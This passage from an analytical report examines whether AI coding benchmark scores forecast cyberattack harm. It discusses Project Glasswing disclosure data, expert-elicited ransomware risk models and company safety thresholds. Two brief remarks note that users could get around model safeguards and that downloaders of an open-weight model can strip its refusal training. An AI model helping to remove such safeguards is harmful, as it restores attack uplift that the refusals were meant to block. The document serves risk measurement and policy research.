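The timing of some of these events makes AI's effect on incidents harder to isolate. Russia invaded Ukraine nine months before ChatGPT came out. In February 2024, police from several countries seized the servers of LockBit, then the most active ransomware group. A researcher who left out these events could attribute the war's effects to AI, or conclude that AI had no effect when the police action had offset it.

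The amount of exposed software is more complicated to control for, because coding models help produce that software. If companies release more programs because AI writes them, and some of those programs have flaws, better coding models could increase attacks without making any attacker more skilled. Controlling for exposed software removes that part of the effect. That is appropriate when estimating how much models help attackers, but not when testing whether rising coding scores predict more harm by any route.

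Defenders' use of the same models also affects how to interpret the regression. If a new model lets attackers break into 40 more companies a quarter and lets defenders prevent 40 other break-ins, the regression will give a coefficient of zero. Zero is a correct forecast of the change in total harm, but it badly underestimates how much the model helps attackers and would mislead a company deciding whether to release the model to everybody.

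In *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks*, Saxe doubts that attacks must grow in step with skill at finding vulnerabilities. By the same reasoning, Saxe argues, cheap chat and voice models should already have caused a flood of scams, and they haven't. This is a fair warning against inferring harm directly from capability trends. But the premise that no flood has occurred is now less secure, because phishing's share of Microsoft's response cases has tripled. An effect can also be hard to see when other forces partly cancel it.

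A regression that included all five influences, the score and a constant would have to estimate seven coefficients from only 15 observations. Adding controls therefore makes the small-sample problem worse, and better statistical technique can't avoid this.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, a sudden gain in AI capability coincided with a sudden change in a security statistic, a kind of event that a long, smooth series lacks. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview. Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity CVEs published by 21 major software makers and open-source projects, and found that the total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. In a later count, Epoch AI found about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July, around five times the highest month before the announcement.

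Mythos Preview's capability is only one possible explanation, because the amount of searching changed too. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and OpenAI started a similar programme on May 7. If the 21 organisations had tripled their spending on searching, and that alone had tripled the number of flaws found, better models would have needed to add only another 21% to produce the 262% increase. Nobody has published the spending figures. Epoch AI itself warns that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

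The timing and size of the rise also depend on which organisations' CVEs are counted. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities*, which covers every organisation that issues them, shows serious CVEs 79% above their 2025 average in March, 57% above it in April and 99% above it in May. The March figure predates the announcement, though some partners had early access by then. Past counts also change as organisations score and amend old entries. Epoch AI first reported that June's count was more than 3.5 times the previous record, but it has since raised that record from about 440 to about 490, and the multiple is now just over three.

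A count of disclosed flaws doesn't measure harm, and this one would have risen just as much if no attacker had done anything. Of the 126 published CVEs that Garrity traced to Glasswing, attackers had exploited one by July, according to Poireault. Attackers also didn't have the model. Epoch AI expects that the strongest models have so far been mostly good for security, probably because of the limits on who can use them. Glasswing therefore tests what happens when defenders get a better tool, and it can't show whether attacks follow when everybody has one.

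Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, comes closer to isolating the effect of access by adding a comparison group. Anthropic's terms bar companies controlled from China, so Chinese firms could not join. Mosk took 13 Glasswing firms and 267 Chinese ones and compared how their monthly disclosures changed between the six months before the launch and the six months after. Subtracting one group's change from the other's removes anything that affected both equally, such as a general rise in bug hunting. (Economists call this difference-in-differences.)

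Disclosures by the Glasswing firms rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or 36 more per firm each month. Mosk also repeated the test with a false launch date a year earlier and found no effect, as expected if the launch caused the rise. The clearest sign that the model mattered is the increase in published flaws that the Glasswing firms' own staff had found, from an average of about 4 per firm each month before the launch to 32 afterwards.

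How much of this comes from Mythos Preview depends on the comparison. Chinese firms also could not use Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. When Mosk allows for a separate change in February, the effect of Mythos access falls to about 63%. The effect is about 40% when the comparison is with 26 large firms outside China over the two months before Anthropic widened the programme. The Chinese firms had their own AI models, and none of these comparisons separates the effect of Mythos Preview from that of the credits that came with it.

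Glasswing may also have affected firms outside the programme. After the launch, independent researchers who had specialised in the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code and about two and a half times as many as before in the code of other non-Chinese vendors. This raises disclosures in the second comparison group, which makes the programme's effect look smaller than it was.

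Mosk found no detectable change in actual attacks. The share of the Glasswing firms' newly disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within three months fell by about two-thirds relative to the large non-Chinese firms, but the number of such flaws did not change significantly, because attackers weren't using most of the extra flaws. This is reassuring, but the numbers are small. At the firms' rate of about 6.5 such flaws a month, one would expect 13 over the two months of the comparison, and chance alone could produce anything from about 6 to 20. Mosk therefore rules out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall.

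### Registering forecasts in advance

A researcher who publishes a forecast before the data arrive can't choose the lag between coding scores and incidents afterwards. The forecast should specify the coding score, the incident count and the lag. It should also set the date for checking the count, because later revisions can change it. The forecast should then be compared with one that uses only past incidents. If the two are equally good, each should be closer to the actual count about half the time. Over twelve quarters, the forecast that uses coding scores would have to be closer at least ten times before luck became an unlikely explanation, since the chance of that happening with equally good forecasts is about 2%.

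Several models will be released and replaced during the three-year wait for results. The researcher could get results sooner by making separate forecasts for different countries or industries, as long as attacks on them don't all rise and fall together. Registering the forecasts in advance makes a negative result worth publishing and a positive one much easier to believe, though it doesn't add data.

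### Comparing types of attack

Models should help more with some crimes than with others. Suppose reported attacks on newly published software flaws rise from 200 to 320 a quarter after a model's release, while reported thefts by employees who already had access rise from 100 to 130. A new reporting law could have raised both counts by 30%. That would account for 260 of the attacks, leaving 60 as the estimated effect of the model. This calculation assumes that the share of incidents that get reported grew by the same proportion for both crimes, but it doesn't require knowing that share.

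This comparison can mislead if criminals switch between types of attack. If ten attacks move from the second type to the first, the gap grows by twenty but the total stays the same. The researcher also has to decide beforehand which types AI helps with, and can easily get this wrong. Mosk classed memory errors, which a crash can confirm, as the flaws that AI finds most easily. But relative to the Chinese firms, the Glasswing firms' disclosures of memory errors rose by about 90%, and their disclosures of other flaws rose by about 115%. A researcher who used the other flaws as an unaffected comparison would have concluded that the model had no effect.

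### Release dates and restrictions

A release date is most useful when nothing else happens near it, which was rare in 2026. In the ten weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, companies released Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4, a cyber version of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2. A before-and-after study of any one of them would also pick up the effects of the others. Sources also disagree about how far Mythos Preview departed from the trend. Epoch AI put it seven months ahead, while the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the latest models' performance as in line with long-term trends.

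Restrictions are more informative because they affect some people and not others. When an open-weight model matches Mythos Preview, attackers will gain that level of ability on a known date. Researchers could then compare products whose makers had used Mythos Preview to search them for vulnerabilities with similar products whose makers had not. If the ability to write exploits leads to attacks, attacks on the unsearched products should grow faster. The comparison would have to use growth instead of totals because Anthropic chose some of the largest software makers for access, and attackers already favour their products.

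A study of a single model release would show whether the model's abilities affect attacks, but not whether its coding score had given warning. To test that, researchers would need to record the gains in coding and hacking at each of many releases, then check whether attacks grew more once attackers could use the models with larger coding gains.

### Honeypots that stay the same

Honeypots, such as the ones VulnCheck runs, are machines set up as bait for attackers. Legitimate users have no reason to connect to them, so almost all the traffic is suspicious, and the data don't depend on victims reporting attacks. If researchers keep the number of machines, their locations, their software and their logging the same for years, a change in the number of suspicious connections has to come from the attackers. The machines could also record the time between a flaw's publication and the first attempt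 to use it, which better coding models would plausibly shorten.

If the machines used to count attacks never change, the counts will drift because attackers lose interest in old software. Researchers could run two sets of machines, one that never changes and one that they update every year by a fixed rule. At each update, they would run the old and new versions side by side for a few months so they could compare counts from before and after the change. They would also have to count separate campaigns instead of connections, since one network of infected computers can connect to the same machine a million times.

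Honeypots mostly record automated attempts on ordinary machines. A careful intruder may recognise a honeypot, and a criminal who phones an employee to get a password never encounters one. Losses could therefore rise sharply while honeypot counts stay steady. Still, the honeypot count is the only one of these measures for which the researcher controls the share of attacks that gets recorded. Because honeypots produce data every day, they could also show a change in the speed of attacks within weeks of a model's release.

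## Risk models that turn benchmark scores into estimates of harm

A few years of incident data are too little to show whether benchmark scores predict attacks. Researchers can estimate harm without a long record of incidents by breaking an attack into steps and asking experts how much an AI model would help with each one. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the experts' judgement.

A benchmark score can at most identify a hazard, a possible source of harm. Risk also depends on how often people attack (frequency) and how much damage each attack does (consequence). *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* argues that benchmarks provide little information about either. A model's score is the same whether a company restricts the model or releases it to everybody, and whether the victim is a hobby website or a hospital.

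Adam Swanda, who co-wrote that objection, later joined a team that tried to fill the gap. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) presents nine risk models, each for one kind of attack. The attackers range from an amateur diverting a company's invoice payments to a leading state's spies stealing weapon designs. Each risk model estimates the yearly damage in dollars if attackers have no useful AI, the best AI of autumn 2025, or an AI that can solve the hardest benchmark tasks.

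### Estimating the baseline

The first step is to choose a scenario. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), counts 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and method, and keeps those that are common, realistic and likely to change with AI. Its most fully documented scenario involves ransomware gangs of about ten skilled people who break into companies with 75 to 250 employees through unpatched software, copy the files, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom.

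The next step is to estimate the damage without AI, using the formula

expected yearly loss = gangs × attempts per gang × chance of success × loss per success

For this scenario, Murray and colleagues calculate 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

The 6.4% chance of success is the product of the chances of nine steps, all of which must succeed. The step least likely to succeed is running malicious code without being stopped, at 50%, followed by getting in at 60% and spreading through the network at 65%. The other six range from 70% to 90%.

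Murray and colleagues had to infer each of the other factors. To estimate the number of gangs, they started with about 700 groups that rent ransomware from larger operators and assumed that 200 of them had about ten members. Of those 200, they estimated that 40% attack companies of this size, 40% both steal and encrypt files, and 29% get in through software flaws. Applying all three percentages leaves about nine gangs, which they rounded to ten, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

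Published incident counts were little help in estimating the number of attempts. One source reported 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022. That would be about 500 a day for every person in the ransomware business, so the figure probably includes every scan or email. Murray and colleagues relied mainly on how many attacks ten people could handle.

They also checked the baseline against an outside figure. If all ransomware groups earned as much per person as these gangs, ransoms would total about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, counted $813 million for 2024. The baseline is therefore at least the right order of magnitude, although the check covers only ransoms, which make up a fifth of the estimated loss.

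### Choosing a benchmark for each factor

Murray and colleagues assigned one of two benchmarks to each factor that AI might change. Cybench is a collection of capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench is based on real flaws that companies had paid researchers to report.

| Factor | Benchmark | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in, running code, gaining administrator rights | BountyBench | fairly well, since the tasks involve similar skills |
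| Number of gangs, attempts per gang | BountyBench | indirectly, through the skills needed early in an attack |
| Spreading through the network | Cybench | poorly, since only a few tasks involve several servers |
| Encrypting files, cost of recovery | Cybench | partly, through its cryptography puzzles |
| Getting the victim to pay, size of the ransom | Cybench | hardly at all |

Neither is a general coding benchmark, and the roughly two dozen candidates that Murray and colleagues considered were all security tests. However, they mention a coding benchmark as the natural choice for a step in which attackers write malware, and the sample question for experts in the methodology paper refers to the "hardest coding task" that an AI can solve.

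In the ransomware scenario, however, a coding score would affect few of the risk model's factors. The gangs get their ransomware ready-made from an operator, and the risk model already gives the preparation stage a 100% chance of success. Better programming could still let a gang make more attempts or help its code get past antivirus software, so a coding benchmark would suit perhaps two of the ten factors. One of the selection rules would also exclude SWE-bench Verified because it is saturated.

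### Asking the experts

The experts see a benchmark task rather than a percentage score, and assume that it is the hardest one an AI can reliably solve. They then estimate, for example, a gang's chance of getting into a company's network with that AI's help. They estimate each factor for five tasks of increasing difficulty. Each time, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. They then discuss and revise their answers.

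Collecting estimates from experts is slow. Murray and colleagues invited 43 security experts, and nine accepted. Each had to make 50 estimates per round for the ransomware scenario alone. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five security experts, and one human expert reviewed its answers. They also ran the model on the ransomware scenario to compare the two methods.

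Applying these estimates to a real AI model requires converting its score into a "hardest task", which can lose a lot of information. Murray and colleagues ranked BountyBench's 47 tasks from easiest to hardest. The best result they knew of came from an OpenAI coding agent, which had found the flaws in tasks 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. Those ranks add up to 113. The ranks of the 14 easiest tasks add up to 105, and adding the fifteenth would exceed 113, so they treated the agent as able to solve tasks 1 to 14 and nothing harder. The agent had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder tasks. They call the procedure imperfect, and they also lacked results for newer models.

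Finally, a computer draws a value for every factor from one expert's range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many thousands of times. The output is a distribution of yearly losses instead of a single figure.

### What the risk models estimate

The next table shows the result of simply multiplying the most likely values in the ransomware scenario. The figures with AI use the AI-generated estimates, and steps that nobody re-estimated keep their baseline values.

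| | No useful AI | Best AI of autumn 2025 | AI that solves the hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 10.4% | 13.2% |
| Loss per success | $0.82m | $0.91m | $0.95m |
| Yearly loss | $104m | about $245m | about $560m |

The AI of autumn 2025 raised no single step's chance of success by more than about 22%, but together the improvements raised the chance of a successful attack by 63%. This is a good reason to model the whole attack, because someone who looked at the steps separately might have dismissed each gain as minor.

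For the AI of autumn 2025, the middle 90% of simulated total losses runs from $9 million to $1.7 billion, and for the strongest AI it runs from $30 million to $2.9 billion. The ranges mostly overlap, so the estimated effect of better AI is small compared with the uncertainty about the crime itself.

The AI of autumn 2025 raised the average estimated loss in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in the amateur's phishing scheme. The average fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. According to the AI-generated explanations, AI tools could mislead or slow down skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues also found that the baseline ranges often included a small chance of very high values, which the AI-generated ranges tended to leave out. This omission lowers the average even if AI has no effect, so the two declines are not good evidence that AI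 makes those attacks less harmful.

### When another step is the bottleneck

A smaller invented example shows what the multiplication can miss. Ten gangs each make 100 attempts a year. They get in 20% of the time, and 10% of those intrusions lead to a successful attack costing $500,000. The expected loss is

10 × 100 × 0.2 × 0.1 × $500,000 = $10 million

If a better AI model doubles the chance of an attacker getting in, the formula's estimate doubles to $20 million. This holds even though the second step is harder, because doubling any factor doubles the product.

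But an intrusion takes work after the gang gets in. If each gang has only enough people to follow up 20 intrusions a year, it was already at its limit. With the better AI, it gets into 40 companies, follows up 20 and succeeds twice, as before. The loss stays at $10 million until something also speeds up the follow-up work. An estimate based on a benchmark that tested only break-ins would have been twice as high.

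The ransomware scenario probably has a limit of this kind. Murray and colleagues assume that half of all attempts fail after one day's work, a quarter fail after five days, and a quarter take ten days and may succeed. If AI eliminated the quick failures and those attempts split evenly between the other two groups, the average attempt would take 7.5 days instead of 4.25. The share of attempts that get to the end would double, but the same staff would have time for 43% fewer attempts, so the number that get to the end would rise by only 13%. The experts could allow for this when they estimate the number of attempts, but the formula doesn't link that number to the chance of success.

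A step that already works most of the time also leaves little room for AI to help. Encrypting the files succeeds in 80% of cases without AI, so even a perfect AI could raise the total by only a quarter by improving that step. For the same reason, Murray and colleagues didn't ask for new estimates for steps with a baseline of 85% or more.

Google DeepMind focused its own 2025 analysis on bottlenecks. Its researchers drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, grouped attacks into seven types, and built 50 challenges to test AI models on the skills that matter most. According to Murray and colleagues, experts estimated the resources each step of an attack requires, and any step that took at least 10% of the total counted as a bottleneck. The researchers then measured how much AI reduced the resources needed for those steps.

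A coding score matters under this method only if programming is a large part of the attacker's effort. If programming takes 5% of the effort, an AI that does all of it saves 5%. If it takes 40%, an AI that halves the work saves 20%. In the ransomware scenario, the slow parts include choosing victims, moving through the network and negotiating, which involve little software engineering.

The cost approach is easier to connect to a test, because researchers can time people with and without AI. But estimating harm from it also requires knowing how many more attacks people would carry out if attacks cost 20% less. Murray and colleagues prefer probabilities because costs mix time, money and knowledge, which are hard to convert into one another. They accept that a cost model gives a simpler idea of how much AI helps, and consider the two approaches complementary.

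### Updating the estimates with Bayesian networks

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, propose a more flexible version of the same idea. They criticize AI companies' safety thresholds for treating risk as a yes-or-no question, and recommend Bayesian networks. These are diagrams in which each point is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity affects another. New evidence about one quantity also changes the probabilities of the others.

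A small invented network shows how a coding score could enter a risk model. Before any tests, there is a 20% chance that a new AI model is good at writing exploits. If it is, the chance of a serious rise in attacks is 50%, and otherwise it is 10%. The overall chance of a serious rise is therefore 18%.

The model then gets a high coding score. Suppose 90% of models that are good at exploits get such a score, but so do 30% of the others. The chance that this one is good at exploits becomes

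(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 43%

and the chance of a serious rise in attacks goes from 18% to 27%. A high score on a hacking test that only 5% of the other models could match would have raised it to 43%. The coding score is worth having if it comes first, but it is much weaker evidence.

Murray and colleagues also use Bayesian networks, in a simplified form that can calculate the overall chance of success but not how success at one step should change the estimate for another. Jackson and colleagues want networks that people can also run backwards, from an observed attack to its likely causes, and that combine benchmark scores with incident data and expert opinion. They suggest checking whether a network given earlier data would have predicted known cases such as the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. That test would be useful, but anyone building a network today already knows about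 the campaign and could unintentionally fit the network to it.

Jackson and colleagues mostly present a plan and do not propose a specific threshold. They warn that there may not be enough data to fill a complex network, and that security companies may exaggerate threats in their reports. They hope to limit this bias by combining many sources, which works only if the sources aren't all biased in the same direction.

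### How much the experts can know

The human experts' estimates of how much AI would increase ransomware losses were much higher than the AI-generated ones, in some cases more than ten times as high. The two sets of estimates differed by an average of 6% on probabilities. They differed mainly on quantities such as the number of gangs, where the AI-generated figures were up to 70% lower. Since the other eight scenarios rely on AI-generated estimates, Murray and colleagues think their totals may be too low.

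Some of the AI-generated estimates are also inconsistent. An AI that can solve harder tasks should help an attacker at least as much as a weaker one, but in the ransomware scenario the most likely value for the chance that the victim pays falls from 34% with the AI of autumn 2025 to 30% with the strongest AI. The human estimates have flaws too. One expert gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every task.

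A different test gave a more encouraging result. Murray and colleagues sent a reviewer twelve baseline probabilities, after secretly changing three of them and the reasons given for those three. The reviewer objected to all three, which suggests that experts don't simply approve whatever they receive. But the test involved only one person, and it covered baseline probabilities, for which there is historical evidence, rather than estimates of what a gang could do with an AI that hasn't been built yet, for which there is none.

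The estimates are weakest for steps that no suitable benchmark covers. The phishing scenario had the largest increase from the AI of autumn 2025, but neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests whether a model can write a convincing email. Murray and colleagues assume that a model's score on technical tasks gives some indication of its other abilities, and they list better benchmarks as future work. Some of their experts doubted this. They argued that older models that were good at programming were usually good at negotiating too, but that newer training methods can improve technical skills without improving persuasion. If they are right, coding scores will become less useful for estimating the risk of fraud as models improve.

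### What the risk models leave out

None of the nine risk models includes defenders' response to AI. Murray and colleagues defend this omission by arguing that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster and that others can add defenders' response to the models later. But Anthropic has since given at least one model, Mythos Preview, to defenders first. Some of the flaws they found with it might otherwise have let a ransomware gang break in.

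The risk models also assume that attackers have full access to the AI. In December 2025 this was a reasonable simplification, because determined users could still get around most safeguards. The assumption doesn't fit an AI model that only selected companies can use. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying the harm estimate by the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access, a factor that would be easy to add but hard to estimate.

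The models also don't capture extreme losses well, because the experts estimate averages and few people have a good sense of how much a one-in-a-thousand disaster adds to an average. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such disasters separately.

### Checking the estimates against real losses

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a rise in losses is hard to link to any particular level of AI ability, but they argue that numbers are easier to prove wrong than words like "significant". If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise is visible, its builders have to revise it.

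A single scenario may be too small for that check. In the ransomware example, the strongest AI would raise the ransoms these gangs collect from about $21 million a year to about $110 million, which adds roughly 11% to the worldwide total that Chainalysis counted for 2024. Average ransom payments halved in a single year in one industry survey, so nobody would notice an increase of that size. But if AI helped every ransomware gang as much, the worldwide total would grow about fivefold, and the absence of that growth would be obvious within a year or two.

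Controlled trials could test individual steps sooner, and Murray and colleagues plan to publish predictions before trials like RAND's. A trial can check the experts' estimates of how much AI helps at a given step, though it can't show how many gangs will exist next year. Until results are available, Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They consider comparisons between risks more reliable, but comparisons between scenarios rest largely on the AI-generated estimates.

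## Coding scores and cyber thresholds in company safety frameworks

AI companies publish frontier safety frameworks, policies that set out the precautions a model's abilities call for. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve of these policies. Nine have capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company has to test more, add safeguards or hold the model back. None of the cyber thresholds METR quotes is a coding score. Coding scores matter earlier, when a company decides which models to examine closely.

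### Where coding scores trigger closer testing

Before testing a model for hacking ability, Microsoft runs benchmarks in six general areas: reasoning, science and mathematics, long texts, spatial understanding, autonomous work with tools, and advanced software engineering. A model that does well enough gets a "deeper capability assessment", in which testers try to get the best hacking performance out of it and then rate its risk as low, medium, high or critical. Microsoft runs the general benchmarks during training and before release, and repeats them at least every six months.

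Microsoft's February 2026 framework says that general benchmarks are "currently" the most useful leading indicator and that the company will use more direct tests as they mature. Microsoft now has less reason to wait, because ExploitBench, ExploitGym and Epoch AI's cyber index measure hacking ability directly. The framework names no benchmarks and gives no cut-off score, so outsiders can't tell how well a model has to program before Microsoft looks more closely.

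It does give three rules for choosing benchmarks. The best models should typically score below 70%. The benchmark should test an advanced general ability, not an application such as predicting financial markets. And it needs enough questions to average out chance variation in the model's answers.

The 70% rule guards against saturation, but it also means Microsoft must replace its benchmarks often. If scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose at a steady pace, the benchmark met the rule for only about six and a half months, barely longer than the six months allowed between assessments. The rule about applications could also exclude hacking tests from the screen, since hacking is arguably an application of programming.

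Magic, a start-up that makes programming models, ties its precautions most directly to a coding score. Under its 2024 AGI Readiness Policy, a score above 50% on LiveCodeBench triggers a full set of tests for dangerous abilities. That threshold was close to the state of the art at the time, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48.8% on problems from spring 2024, according to METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*. Leading models passed 50% long ago. If every new model exceeds the threshold, the company tests them all, which does no harm, but the threshold no longer provides any warning.

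METR's document is a template for developers well behind the leaders. They can skip intensive testing as long as their models stay below set scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming, and on a simple test for each danger. A single score above its cut-off ends the exemption. The programming test is HumanEval, which asks for short Python functions. For hacking, the template suggests Cybench or eyeballvul, a test of finding vulnerabilities. It also uses LiveCodeBench, but as a warning sign that a model could automate AI research. METR leaves the cut-off scores blank for developers to fill in, and cautions that simple benchmarks are "only an approximate proxy for risky capabilities".

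Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a company may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed if, among other conditions, the new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks. In METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws on the Code, this status exempts a model from the full six-monthly reassessment and from outside evaluation. An error here is more serious than in Microsoft's screen because it removes two later checks that might have caught it. But the company has to establish the status separately for each kind of risk, so a low coding score alone should not be enough.

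*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, lists nine cyber benchmarks that the Forum's members have cited, including SWE-bench Verified, a coding test. Three members cite it (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI), as many as cite Cybench. The Forum also uses SWE-bench Verified as its example when it suggests that companies link particular attack scenarios to benchmark results, but it doesn't explain how a task such as repairing Django's username check would bear on an attack. OpenAI introduced the test to track how well models work autonomously, which its framework treated as a separate risk from cybersecurity. The listing may therefore show only that the companies' reports mention the test.

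### The six companies' cyber thresholds

The Forum also collected its members' cyber thresholds as they stood in January 2026. The table gives shortened versions of them, along with the public benchmarks the Forum found in each company's reports. The companies also use private tests.

| Company and level | What the model would have to do | Public benchmarks cited |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities | CVE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified |
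| OpenAI, Critical | find and exploit zero-days in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction | as above |
| Anthropic | greatly improve or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | Cybench, CyberGym, SWE-bench Verified |
| Google DeepMind | help with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm | SWE-bench Verified |
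| Meta | take over a well-protected company network, exploit critical zero-days before defenders can patch them, or run long scams on a large scale | Cybench, CyberSecEval 4 |
| Microsoft, High | give attackers of low to medium skill meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks | SecBench |
| Microsoft, Critical | give low-skilled attackers meaningful help with major vulnerabilities, or let experts beat well-defended targets in new ways | as above |
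| Amazon | give moderately skilled attackers material help in finding valuable new vulnerabilities and automating their exploitation | Cybench, CTIBench, CyberMetric, SECURE |

Anthropic's entry was an ability it had promised to investigate, not a formal threshold, and the company has since replaced the policy that contained it. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8 and was the fifth version in less than five months, based on the dates Anthropic lists for the earlier ones. Judgements made a few months apart may therefore rest on different rules.

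Most of the thresholds describe a model that lets unskilled people carry out sophisticated attacks, or one that carries out whole attacks alone. Both descriptions leave a lot to judgement. The Forum acknowledges that nobody has defined "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help, and that companies have to decide for themselves. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version of OpenAI's policy, describes a gap in the High level, whose definition requires "automating" even though AI might make human hackers far more effective before it automates their work. The GTG-1002 espionage campaign, which people still directed, was close to that case.

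### How OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before release for a model that reaches its High capability level. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, so a benchmark score published at launch would come too late to prompt them.

OpenAI started preparing for its models to reach the High cybersecurity risk level because of their scores on hacking tests. GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag test in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI then said it would plan as though each new model could reach High. It later judged GPT-5.6 Sol to be High but not Critical.

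OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) reported that recent tests of Astra showed large advances in "agentic coding and cybersecurity". From these results and experts' assessments, the company concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all the model's autonomous work. Because the announcement mentions coding and hacking results together, it doesn't show whether coding results alone would have led OpenAI to the same conclusion.

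Twenty-seven days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that Astra was its first Critical model. The evidence included more than benchmark scores. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, in expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and in the core of an operating system and wrote working exploits for them. OpenAI still released the model, with stronger safeguards, and planned to offer its most advanced hacking functions only to a group of testers at first.

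### Whether the tests measure the ability in the threshold

The tests of Astra came close to what the Critical threshold describes, which concerns zero-days in real, well-defended systems. Someone still had to judge whether the systems tested could represent the "many" critical systems in the threshold. Capture-the-flag tasks are further from the threshold than those tests. Coding benchmarks are much further, since a model can fix a large number of bugs without breaking into any system.

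Reflection, an AI company, built its open-weight model Beam mainly for coding, reasoning and autonomous work, and tested it on fifty private hacking challenges from Irregular. Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges, about half of the 21 medium ones and a few of the 14 hard ones, but not the single one rated "expert". The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calls strong performance on such challenges "necessary but not sufficient evidence of real-world offensive uplift", partly because nobody defends the targets.

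If success on these tasks is necessary for real hacking, they can serve as a first screen, because a low score is enough to rule out that danger. Success is not sufficient for real hacking, so a high score can't establish that a model is dangerous.

A low score rules out dangerous cyber ability only if it reflects what the model can really do. Beam missed five easy challenges, while most of the models tested alongside it solved all or nearly all of the easy set. But it solved more of the hard challenges than all but one of those models, and a lack of skill would not usually produce that pattern. Reflection had trained Beam to refuse some hacking requests and had not tuned its agent software for hacking, and either could have made it fail easy challenges. Anyone who downloads the model can change both its refusal behavior and the agent software.

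Meta's tests of Code World Model, a small open-weight model for programming, give a clearer negative result. The model competes with larger ones on software engineering benchmarks, so a coding screen might well have flagged it. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes what happened when the company then tested it on hacking, with ten attempts at each task:

- On Cybench, it solved 10 of the 40 tasks.
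- On Hack The Box, a training site for hackers, it failed to take over any of ten machines. Meta had told it which kinds of vulnerability to look for and supplied the result of any step it couldn't complete.
- In a private set of exploitation tasks, it solved 1 of 12.

A model that fails with that much help is very unlikely to take over a fully patched company network by itself, which is Meta's first threshold. Meta rated the risk "moderate" and released the model. Llama 4 Maverick, a general-purpose model, completed an average of 54% of the steps on the Hack The Box machines, compared with 41% for the specialized coding model.

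Meta notes that this evidence is limited because the model had only basic tools and fifteen minutes per attempt, and none of the tests reproduced a company network. Meta also assumed that attackers would not retrain the model, which is optimistic for a model that anyone can download.

A more precise threshold would reduce the need for judgement but not remove it. Under METR's draft based on the EU Code, a model reaches the threshold when it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that take a typical expert eight hours. In Lyptus Research's tests, GPT-5.3 Codex would fall well below that threshold or above it, depending on the token limit. A time-based threshold therefore also has to specify how much computing testers allow, preferably as much as a serious attacker could afford.

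### Whether that ability leads to harm

Even a perfect test of hacking ability would not show how much harm that ability would cause. The Frontier Model Forum lists how test performance translates into risk among its unanswered questions. It recommends that companies combine several kinds of evidence, but says nobody yet knows which combination shows that a model has crossed a threshold.

Some harm doesn't depend on the abilities that the companies test. Meta's third threshold concerns large-scale scams, but its hacking tests of Code World Model addressed only the first two. The frameworks also focus on how AI helps beginners. According to the Forum, they generally contain little about skilled, well-funded groups, which might do the most damage.

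The comparison a company chooses can matter as much as the test. Reflection and Meta both judged their models partly by whether they were more dangerous than existing open-weight models. This is sensible for a single release, because another model of the same ability gives attackers little they don't already have. But repeated comparisons can hide a large change. If each release is 5% more capable than the last, no single step looks important, yet after fifteen releases the newest model is about twice as capable as the first. Jackson and colleagues warn that this kind of comparison can gradually make an intolerable risk seem normal.

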